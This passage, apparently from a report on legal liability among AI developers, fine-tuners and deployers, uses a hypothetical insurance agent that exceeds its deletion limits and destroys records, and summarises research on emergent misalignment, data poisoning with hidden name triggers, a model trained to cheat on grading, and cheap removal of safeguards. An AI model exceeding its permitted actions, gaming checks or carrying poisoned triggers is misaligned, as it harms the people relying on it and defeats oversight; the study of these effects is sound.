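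Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, which its chief executive blamed on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gives the filing date as 12 October and announces court-approved procedures for selling the business. Future claimants who cannot collect from a bankrupt app maker will have even more reason to pursue the companies behind it.

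### Warning somebody who should know better

A might also argue that it warned a knowledgeable company, which should have dealt with the danger. American law accepts this argument in some settings. A drug maker usually satisfies its duty to warn by informing the prescribing doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Suppliers of industrial materials have a similar defence. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court set two conditions for this defence. The supplier must warn its buyer adequately, or sell to a buyer that it knows is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on that buyer to warn the people further down the chain.

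Suppose A told B that the model had exceeded its deletion limits in 3 out of 100 tests, and B kept this from C. A would have a reasonable defence against the claim that it failed to warn. Its defence against the claim that the model was badly designed would be weaker, because a warning generally does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have removed. A also could not rely on warning the outsiders, because they have no say over how C runs its agent and a warning protects them only if B or C acts on it.

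A vague warning should count for less than the test result. Nearly every AI company tells its customers that its models make mistakes, and this doesn't help C decide whether to make a backup. In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar defence in a case about the AI summaries Google shows above its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued that users can check the summaries themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court held Google liable and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

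Unlike the *Garcia* order, this ruling found liability, although Schneier wrote at the time of what would follow "if the German ruling holds". Its relevance to A is also limited. Google ran the product itself, so it was both developer and deployer and could blame only its readers. A could blame an insurer with a technical staff and a contract. But the ruling suggests that general awareness of AI's unreliability won't necessarily move responsibility onto whoever relies on the output. If courts demand specific warnings, developers will have a reason to test carefully and report the results, because they need to find a fault before they can warn others about it.

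### Treating the vendor as its customer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that software Workday sells to employers for screening applications discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that the employers made the decisions. The applicants argue that the employers handed part of the decision to Workday, making it their agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. American discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, so under this theory Workday is directly liable despite its customers' involvement.

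In 2024 the federal court in northern California allowed this theory to proceed past a motion to dismiss. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, wrongly says that in this case a company "was held liable as a principal". No court has found Workday liable, and the applicants call Workday the agent, while the employers would be the principals.

The case has since grown. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim, and that more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law, ruling that Workday's headquarters in the state was enough to support them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November Workday asked the court to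 break up the age collective and reject wider class actions that could include millions of people. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date for the age collective.

In its November filings, Workday uses the length of the supply chain in its defence. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age collective. If the judge agrees that the applicants' experiences differ too much to be heard together, the applicants may have to sue one by one, and few will find that worthwhile. Workday could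 therefore benefit even if the agency theory is sound.

The theory would fit B better than A, because C delegated claims to B's claims-handling product but delegated nothing to A, which only supplied a general-purpose model. Hilbert acknowledges that it is unclear how agency law extends to the company whose training choices shaped a system's tendencies. *Mobley* also depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, which would not help policyholders whose files have disappeared.

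### The UK Taskforce's view of English law

In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a non-binding statement on how English judges would probably decide liability for unintended harm from AI. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the AI supply chain, and negligence to be the main route where no contract applies.

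Under this view, A would usually be in a strong position. The Taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because the model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable. But the developer of a specialised product, such as a tool that helps radiologists read scans, may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect. This implies that the radiologist's involvement would be a weak defence for the developer when such errors cause harm.

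This would leave more of the risk with B and C. A&O Shearman describes the application developer as part of a "squeezed middle", because its customers may hold it responsible for faults while the model's supplier refuses to share the cost.

The Taskforce does not rule out liability for a developer that creates a "source of danger", for example by releasing a model without suitable safeguards despite knowing it could do certain kinds of harm if misused. It expects such cases to be rare, and thinks that the more general the system is, the more extreme the circumstances must be. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, since a misused AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage than a knife. Unlike a knife maker, a developer can also often keep control of its model after the sale,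 by monitoring use or suspending an account.

The Taskforce also concluded that an application developer that has issued updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman sees an obvious danger that this will discourage developers from updating, but expects other considerations to outweigh it. A developer that stays passive may owe a duty anyway, and will then find it harder to show that it took reasonable care. Not updating also makes an accident, and therefore a lawsuit, more likely.

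### How specific must foresight be?

The outcome of these disputes often depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Hardly anybody at A could have foreseen that an agent built by B would delete nearly identical claims files from C's record system, but anyone there could have foreseen that some agent would delete files it should have kept. C's mistake looks extraordinary under the first description and routine under the second.

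Developers have a fair argument for the narrower description. A cannot inspect every customer's database or review every prompt, and a firm that had to do so might offer its model only to a few large companies. A developer that has to pay for every misuse may also withhold products that do more good than harm. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who similarly fears that strict liability would discourage AI systems that are beneficial overall. And if B and C could always make A pay, they would have less reason to keep backups.

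The argument for the broader description is that the maker of a general-purpose product can foresee many uses because it advertises the product for them. If A promotes its model for agents in every industry, it should expect that one might handle insurance claims. If generality were a defence, a company could reduce its liability by saying less about what its product is for. The Taskforce's reasoning carries some of this risk, because it treats a wide range of uses mainly as a reason why any one of them is hard to foresee.

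In *Locating fault for AI harms*, Fraser and Suzor (2025) apply systems theory to foreseeability, reasonable care and causal responsibility. In safety engineering, systems theory explains accidents by poorly controlled interactions between people, machines and organisations, often without any single broken part. Under this approach, A in the insurance case would need to foresee that a model with deletion rights could interact badly with an unfamiliar record system, but not the exact sequence of events. A would also need to consider which controls it could supply itself and which it had to ask B and C for. This fits how courts treat barriers around roadworks. But everyone can foresee that something may go wrong when systems interact, and if that were enough, nobody would be excused for lack of foresight.

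A workable middle position is to ask whether A could have taken a reasonable precaution against this type of harm without knowing the details of C's business. Training and testing a model to respect deletion limits is such a precaution, because the same work protects an insurer, a hospital and a bank. Learning which of C's files only look like duplicates would require knowing C's business. Hilbert proposes grading each party's responsibility by how specific and foreseeable its intentions were, which leads to a similar division. He would hold developers responsible for a system's basic tendencies and known failures, judged by safety testing and the contexts in which they could expect people to use it.

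In principle, A gains nothing by leaving failures unknown, because negligence law applies an objective standard under which, as Choi explains, ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. In practice, A may gain something, because the outsiders can ask for the results of tests A ran, but if A ran none, they must convince a court of what the results would have been.

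## What does fine-tuning change, and who answers for the result?

B changed A's model, so A can argue that the fault arose after A supplied the model. The strength of this argument depends on what fine-tuning does inside a model and on when the law stops treating the result as A's product.

### How a small change spreads

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of text. During training, software compares each prediction with the text that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on new examples, starting from the weights that the original training produced. Fine-tuning on B's insurance files therefore changes how the model processes everything else as well as insurance work.

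The change can be tiny. Many fine-tuners leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. Models store weights in tables, and one such table, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, adds two lists of 4,096 numbers, u and v. If x is the model's internal state when it reaches this table, the output changes from Wx to Wx + u(v · x). The number v · x measures how strongly the pattern v is present in x, and the adapter pushes the output in the direction u by that amount. If u affects only answers about insurance, the push changes little else. But if the model already uses that direction for something general, such as the attitude its answers express, the push can change its answers on any subject where the pattern v appears.

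### From weaker refusals to broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can damage its safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After this training, the share of harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from about 5% to over 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for a small Llama 2 model from Meta.

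In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. On a set of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about later work, gives examples of such answers, including encouraging users to harm themselves and declaring that AI should enslave humans.

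Owain Evans, a member of the team, described the comparison tests in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason produced almost none, so the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so this failure differs from the one Qi and colleagues found. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures the two separately, and compares each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one. The difference could matter in court, because a warning from A only that fine-tuning weakens refusals would hardly have prepared B for an agent that becomes generally careless or hostile.

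Other teams have reproduced the effect in very different models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in a model with only half a billion weights, and with a single rank-1 adapter of the kind described above. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

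One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen an unpleasant one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, identified an internal feature for such a character, which became active before the usual tests detected any misalignment. Such a mechanism would explain how a small adapter can have such a large effect, since it only has to strengthen something already there. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says it is still contested why narrow data has such broad effects.

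### Data that passes inspection

B might try to protect itself by checking its files. The OpenAI study mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000 and found that misalignment appeared when between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. A firm with a few bad files might therefore avoid misalignment, although the persona feature was already active at 5%. Repair also seemed to need little training, as 35 steps on correct health advice reduced the misaligned answers to 0.5%.

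A repaired model can still misbehave in settings that resemble the bad data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. On the eight standard questions, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction that resembled the coding data, the model occasionally gave misaligned answers to two of them. B could repair its model, test it and sell it in good faith without finding the remaining problem.

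Adding good data can even make a fine-tuned model's behavior worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small model to reply only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had written for other people without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long still produced no German.

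Their explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists. Training cannot tell which of them goes with the hidden trait, and tends to credit the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves only the name. A simple statistical model expresses this as

T = 1 / (1 + s/p + s/(r + qn))

where T is the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the name, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, while r and s represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values r = 50 and s = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, T is about 0.03 without clean data. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is about 0.76. The formula does not explain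 everything, since a large enough amount of poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data.

Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour. In their training examples, an assistant cheats on how its work is graded after an instruction says that only a passing grade matters. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when that instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When harmless examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at about 4.5%, so a normal test would have missed the change. The language experiments covered only two small models and used data that the researchers had poisoned themselves. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens by accident.

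The result still makes it hard to assign responsibility in a supply chain. Suppose a supplier sells B a batch of claims files with a hidden trait and a distinctive template, and B mixes them with its own clean files. Each batch could pass a test by itself, so the supplier could prove that its files had no effect on their own, and B could prove that its own files were clean. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and other marks of origin before mixing data, though they have not tested this. The supplier could remove its own template, but only B knows what else is going into the mixture.

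Screening individual examples also has limits. The poisoned lists in the number experiment contained no German, so a screen that checked each list for German would have passed them all. An attacker with a copy of B's screen might also keep rewriting harmful files until they passed. This is less likely with ordinary claims files, which nobody has written to beat a screen. But if harm follows, a clean screening result would be better evidence that B took care than that its data was harmless.

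### Why each company can blame the other

Suppose B's files were honest records in which staff deleted duplicates quickly and never wrote down why. Training on them made A's model careless about limits of every kind, and C's records disappeared. The records survive when A's expert runs the original model without B's training, and also when B's expert trains another company's model on the same files. A and B can each truthfully say that the loss would not have happened without the other's contribution, but this clears neither of them, because B's files and the weakness in A's model were both but-for causes.

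*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes close to making this comparison. The researchers found a set of directions in a model's internal state that they linked to a misaligned persona. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while continuously removing those directions, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. The harmful data therefore seems to have worked through something the model already contained.

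Other evidence also suggests that the starting model matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that the original effect was especially strong in GPT-4o and, among models with published weights, in Qwen-Coder-32B. So B may have been unlucky in its choice of supplier.

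This does not show that A was careless. Any model that learns from human writing may pick up some unpleasant characters, and nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose model that stays safe under every fine-tune. The experiments don't entirely excuse B either. Except in the work of Qi and colleagues, somebody had deliberately put bad examples in the data, and training on secure code did no damage. B's position is most like the studies if B's files contained bad habits that B should have noticed.

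The date of the fine-tuning also matters. Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the first publication on emergent misalignment found the result highly unexpected. A company that fine-tuned a model in 2024 could say with some justification that no reasonable firm would have expected broad misalignment, and if A could say the same, the outsiders would face a fault gap. By late 2026 that excuse is much weaker. A can fine-tune its own model on the kinds of data customers use and check what goes wrong, and B can run the same behavioural tests before and after its training. Neither precaution would catch everything, as *Conditional misalignment* shows, but a company that took neither would have trouble calling the result unforeseeable.

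### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem by deciding who counts as the provider, the party that must make sure a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 25 deals with systems the Act classes as high-risk, for example because they screen job applicants or assess people for credit. A later party becomes the provider of such a system in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
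- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the first provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the intended purpose. The test depends on the change's effects, not its size. That suits fine-tuning in principle, but a company can make a substantial modification without realising it if the change in behaviour appears only in settings it did not test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose models and agents are harder to determine in the first place.

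Article 25 may not apply to the insurance agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but not handling claims. If C also started using B's agent to set health premiums, however, C would become the provider of a high-risk system, and B would stop being the provider of that particular system.

As the first provider, B would still have duties to C, the new provider, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. B would have to supply technical documentation, tell C about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. C would also need a written agreement with A, the supplier of the underlying model, on the information and help that C requires to comply. The Act now allows fines of up to 15 million euros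 or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties.

B can easily avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of sale might be enough, and most customers would have little reason to object to it when they buy. (Read literally, the exception would also make B the provider again, which is probably not what the legislature meant.) Even when the duty applies, B must pass on only the failure modes it knows about, so the duty gives it no reason to look for more.

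None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, and most were still unfinished.

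### A third of the original compute

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not suspend them. The rules require a provider to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model, so the European Commission proposed an answer in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

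In principle, fine-tuners become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

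A rough calculation shows how far an ordinary fine-tune falls below this line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token (a short piece of text). Suppose A trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. B then fine-tunes it with one pass through 6,000 files of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total.

| | Operations | Multiple of B's compute |
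|---|---|---|
| B's fine-tune | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| A's original training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 million |
| One-third line | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million |
| Substitute line if B cannot find out or estimate A's compute | 3.3 × 10²² | 26,000 |

If B updates the same model on the same number of files, the number of weights cancels out, leaving a comparison between B's 3 million tokens and A's 15 trillion. B would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Yet 6,000 examples were enough for Betley and colleagues to misalign GPT-4o. The Commission offers a substitute threshold to fine-tuners who cannot know or estimate the original compute, and in this example it is about 60 times lower than the real one. B could therefore become a provider with far less training if A kept its compute secret.

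Applying the line also requires knowing who modified the model. If B uploads its files and A's servers run the training, either company might count as the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case and may take into account who controls the weights. A keeps that control if it only sells access, but loses it if it publishes the weights.

California's legislature set absolute thresholds in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over 100 million dollars to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than 10 million dollars. Otherwise, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that the modified version did not cause catastrophic harm. This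 would have made the original developer responsible for many fine-tunes it had never seen, but also given it a reason to make its model harder to turn dangerous through fine-tuning. Newsom objected that the bill focused on size and cost rather than on whether a model was used in risky settings.

### Is a cheap test good enough?

The Commission knows that compute is an imperfect measure, but defends it because many companies have to work out whether they are providers and need a test that is simple to check. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson made the same point about the related threshold for general-purpose models. A test based on behaviour would require every small firm with a customised chatbot to run evaluations and perhaps argue about the results. It could also miss misalignment that stays hidden until a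 prompt resembles the training data.

This is a good argument as far as paperwork goes. A company that trains on trillions of extra tokens has probably added a lot of data that regulators and copyright holders want to know about, while someone who trains on 6,000 files usually hasn't. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that fine-tuners should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and in its guidelines the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present.

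The argument is much weaker for safety. The Commission justifies extra duties above the line partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. But the experiments show that small modifications can also have unexpected effects. A small fine-tune may remove a safeguard that took A months to build, while a company that uses vast amounts of compute to teach a model Finnish might change the model's safety less.

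It would be worse still to use the one-third line to decide who pays for a harm. A regulator needs a simple test because it has to sort thousands of models in advance, but a court considering one damaged set of records can examine what B's training did. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act and expressly not to liability, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive has its own rule on substantial modification. B's lawyer may still point out that regulators did not consider B the provider of the modified model, but that spared B a duty to write documentation and has no bearing on whether B trained the model carefully.

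The amendments of 2026 did not write the one-third figure into the Act, and the Commission can revise it as technology changes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, a year after the ones described here. The date may be a misprint, or these may be a newer version, so a company close to the one-third threshold should check which text applies. B is far below it. The rules for general-purpose models require A to document the model it trained, but they don't require anyone to document how B's 6,000 files changed it.

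## Who answers for a model that anyone can download and change?

Suppose that in the insurance case A publishes its model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and change them. B, the fine-tuner, is now a pseudonymous account rather than a company with an office and contracts. The account is on Hugging Face, a site that hosts nearly three million models. B trains A's model to stop asking for confirmation before it deletes anything, and uploads the result under a new name. C downloads it, uses it to build its own claims agent and loses the records.

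### What A gives up by publishing

When customers reach a model through a developer's servers, the developer can log their requests, look for misuse and close accounts. It can also fix a fault for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not have withdrawn in the same way.

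A published model runs on other people's computers, so A has no logs from C's agent, and B can remove any filters that A released with the weights. If A finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but C has to hear about it and install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers cannot trace a misuse back to its source. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, helped to write the framework. The framework treats it as an open question who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

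Publishing the model gives the outsiders one advantage. C's copy stays as it was, so the outsiders' expert can run it again and compare it with A's original without A's permission. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may have changed or retired it by the time anyone sues.

### What the outsiders have to establish

Anyone tracing responsibility for a modified model must first find out which model it was built from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that over 60% of models on Hugging Face name no parent, and the site does not verify the names that uploaders do give. Established companies have left this information out too. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.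 An independent developer found the connection within hours in data returned by Cursor's servers. Moonshot had authorised the arrangement, and Cursor's co-founder called the omission a mistake.

The outsiders can at least ask a court to order C to hand over its copy of the model, but the victim of a cyberattack may have only the malicious code.

They must then identify B and show that B's change mattered. Hugging Face may have an email address for the account, but it may not reveal who B is. B may also have started from a version that several other people had already changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) finds verifiable examples of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", and suggests this may be partly because a direct causal link is hard to prove. The shortage of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare.

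Finally, the outsiders can collect from B only if B has money. Suppose the chance of identifying B is 30%, the chance of then proving that B's change caused the loss is 50%, and the chance that B can pay is 10%. The overall chance of collecting is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.5%, which makes a claim for 10 million dollars worth about 150,000 dollars before legal costs. The outsiders would do better to sue C, which gave a stranger's model the power to delete its records. After a cyberattack, though, the deployer is the criminal, and A may be the only party with money that the victim can find.

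### Testing a model's ancestry

If nobody has recorded where a model came from, an expert can compare its weights with those of possible parents. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Treating each model's weights as one long list, w for the first model and v for the second, the expert calculates

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

The result is close to 1 if one model is a light fine-tune of the other and close to 0 if different teams trained them separately. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a sample of the weights this way and also takes three other measurements. In one check, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

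In tests on models whose makers had documented the parent, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 cases. It also reported no false relationship in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The sample is small, and two harder cases were scored separately. The tool found no match for a model that its makers had extended from 32 layers to 48, and its result for a heavily compressed copy was inconclusive. It also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the two models share no weights.

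The tool can sometimes estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model, which is made by combining the weights of several others. The maker of Monarch-7B had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. A court should not use such figures to divide a loss, because a parent that supplied 30% of the weights may have supplied all of the harmful behaviour.

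B can also disguise the weights. Many of a model's internal units can swap places without affecting its answers, much as reordering the rows of a spreadsheet doesn't change the total. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), this shuffling removed about 95% of the signal from comparing fine-tuned versions of four well-known models with their parents, though it didn't affect the paper's own method. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that disguising the weights made an earlier method fail.

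If the expert can't get the weights, the model's answers offer weaker evidence. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same short prompts and calculate

μ = (prompts on which both models produce the same next token) / (all prompts)

Because any two language models agree some of the time, the test also measures how often the suspect model agrees with unrelated ones. If C's model agrees with A's on 620 of 1,000 prompts, but with the most similar unrelated model on only 400, the agreement is probably not a coincidence. In trials on over 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. That may be accurate enough to justify demanding C's weights, but up to one accusation in ten would be false. The models in the trials were also fairly small, with at most 4 billion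 weights, and the method assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding a model's origin. *TokenPrint* (2026) similarly concludes that outputs cannot reliably establish a model's exact origin.

Some tests for identifying a modified model are least reliable when victims would most need them. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes identifying models by the internal pattern that makes them refuse harmful requests. This pattern survives ordinary fine-tuning and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, and a criminal would want to use those attacks.

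Experts' results can also remain in dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir describe an anonymous group's July 2025 comparison of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group found a correlation of 0.927 in one pattern between the two models' weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

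A could make tracing easier by hiding an identifying mark in the weights before publishing them. Casper and colleagues report that some marks survive considerable tampering, although distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. Liability alone does not give A much reason to add a mark that would help victims identify A, though it might want one to enforce its licence.

### What A can do before release

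A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which filtering out a whole technical field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, produced models that resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found a filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. A model that never learned the biology can still answer questions about it if someone gives it a textbook.

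Filtering seems to do much less to shape a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. This is a problem in the insurance case because respecting deletion limits is a tendency, and A can't create it by leaving out documents about deletion.

A can also try to make the model's safeguards harder to remove. The inventors of such methods often report that they withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but when other teams attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Even if a safeguard lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to defeat it.

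Staged release lets A learn about problems while it can still decide not to publish the weights. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A could use the period before publication to run trial fine-tunes, including the kind a criminal might attempt.

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. They found mentions of selecting training data for safety for six models, tests of deliberately altered versions for one, and staged release or training to resist tampering for none. Some developers may have done more than they reported. But because American courts consider industry custom, a developer sued over a 2025 release could argue that hardly anyone took more precautions. That argument is weaker for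 releases in late 2026.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of a precaution

In October 2026, Moonshot said that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's hacking ability had grown as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this to security material in its general data and security tasks in later training, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

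Moonshot then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A model solved a task if it could make the flawed program run code of the model's choice within three attempts. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version still solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same test the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

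The released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so the cuts evidently left it very good at ordinary programming. After this example, a court could reasonably expect other developers to measure their models' hacking ability and consider similar cuts, though a developer that did neither might still not have to pay damages.

Suppose a criminal carries out a successful attack with a model from another developer that made no cuts. If real attacks resemble Moonshot's test and the cuts never help a model solve a task, then of every 90.5 attacks that succeed with the uncut model, 81 would also have succeeded with the cuts. The chance that the cuts would have prevented this attack is therefore (90.5 − 81)/90.5, or about 10%. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so the developer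 would win even if the court found it careless.

A victim of an attack made with K3.1 Pro might instead argue that Moonshot should not have published such a capable model. If we assume Moonshot had offered the public nothing better than K3, the same calculation gives (81 − 33.3)/81, or about 59%. Moonshot could reply that the criminal would otherwise have used DeepSeek's model. This reply might succeed under a plain but-for test, but it fails under Wright's and Halpern's tests because a model the criminal did not use, like the deletion planned for midnight, did not cause the harm.

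Moonshot's published figures show that it knew, before it released the weights, how well the model could hack. That knowledge could also count against Moonshot, as the allegations about Google's internal research counted against Google in *Garcia*.

### Should the developer have to pay?

When A publishes its weights, it judges the model acceptable in anyone's hands and after any change. A makes this choice deliberately and cannot reverse it. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the decision rests solely on the developer's judgment, without shared standards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the US government's voluntary safety review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Liability may therefore be one of the few outside pressures on A to judge carefully.

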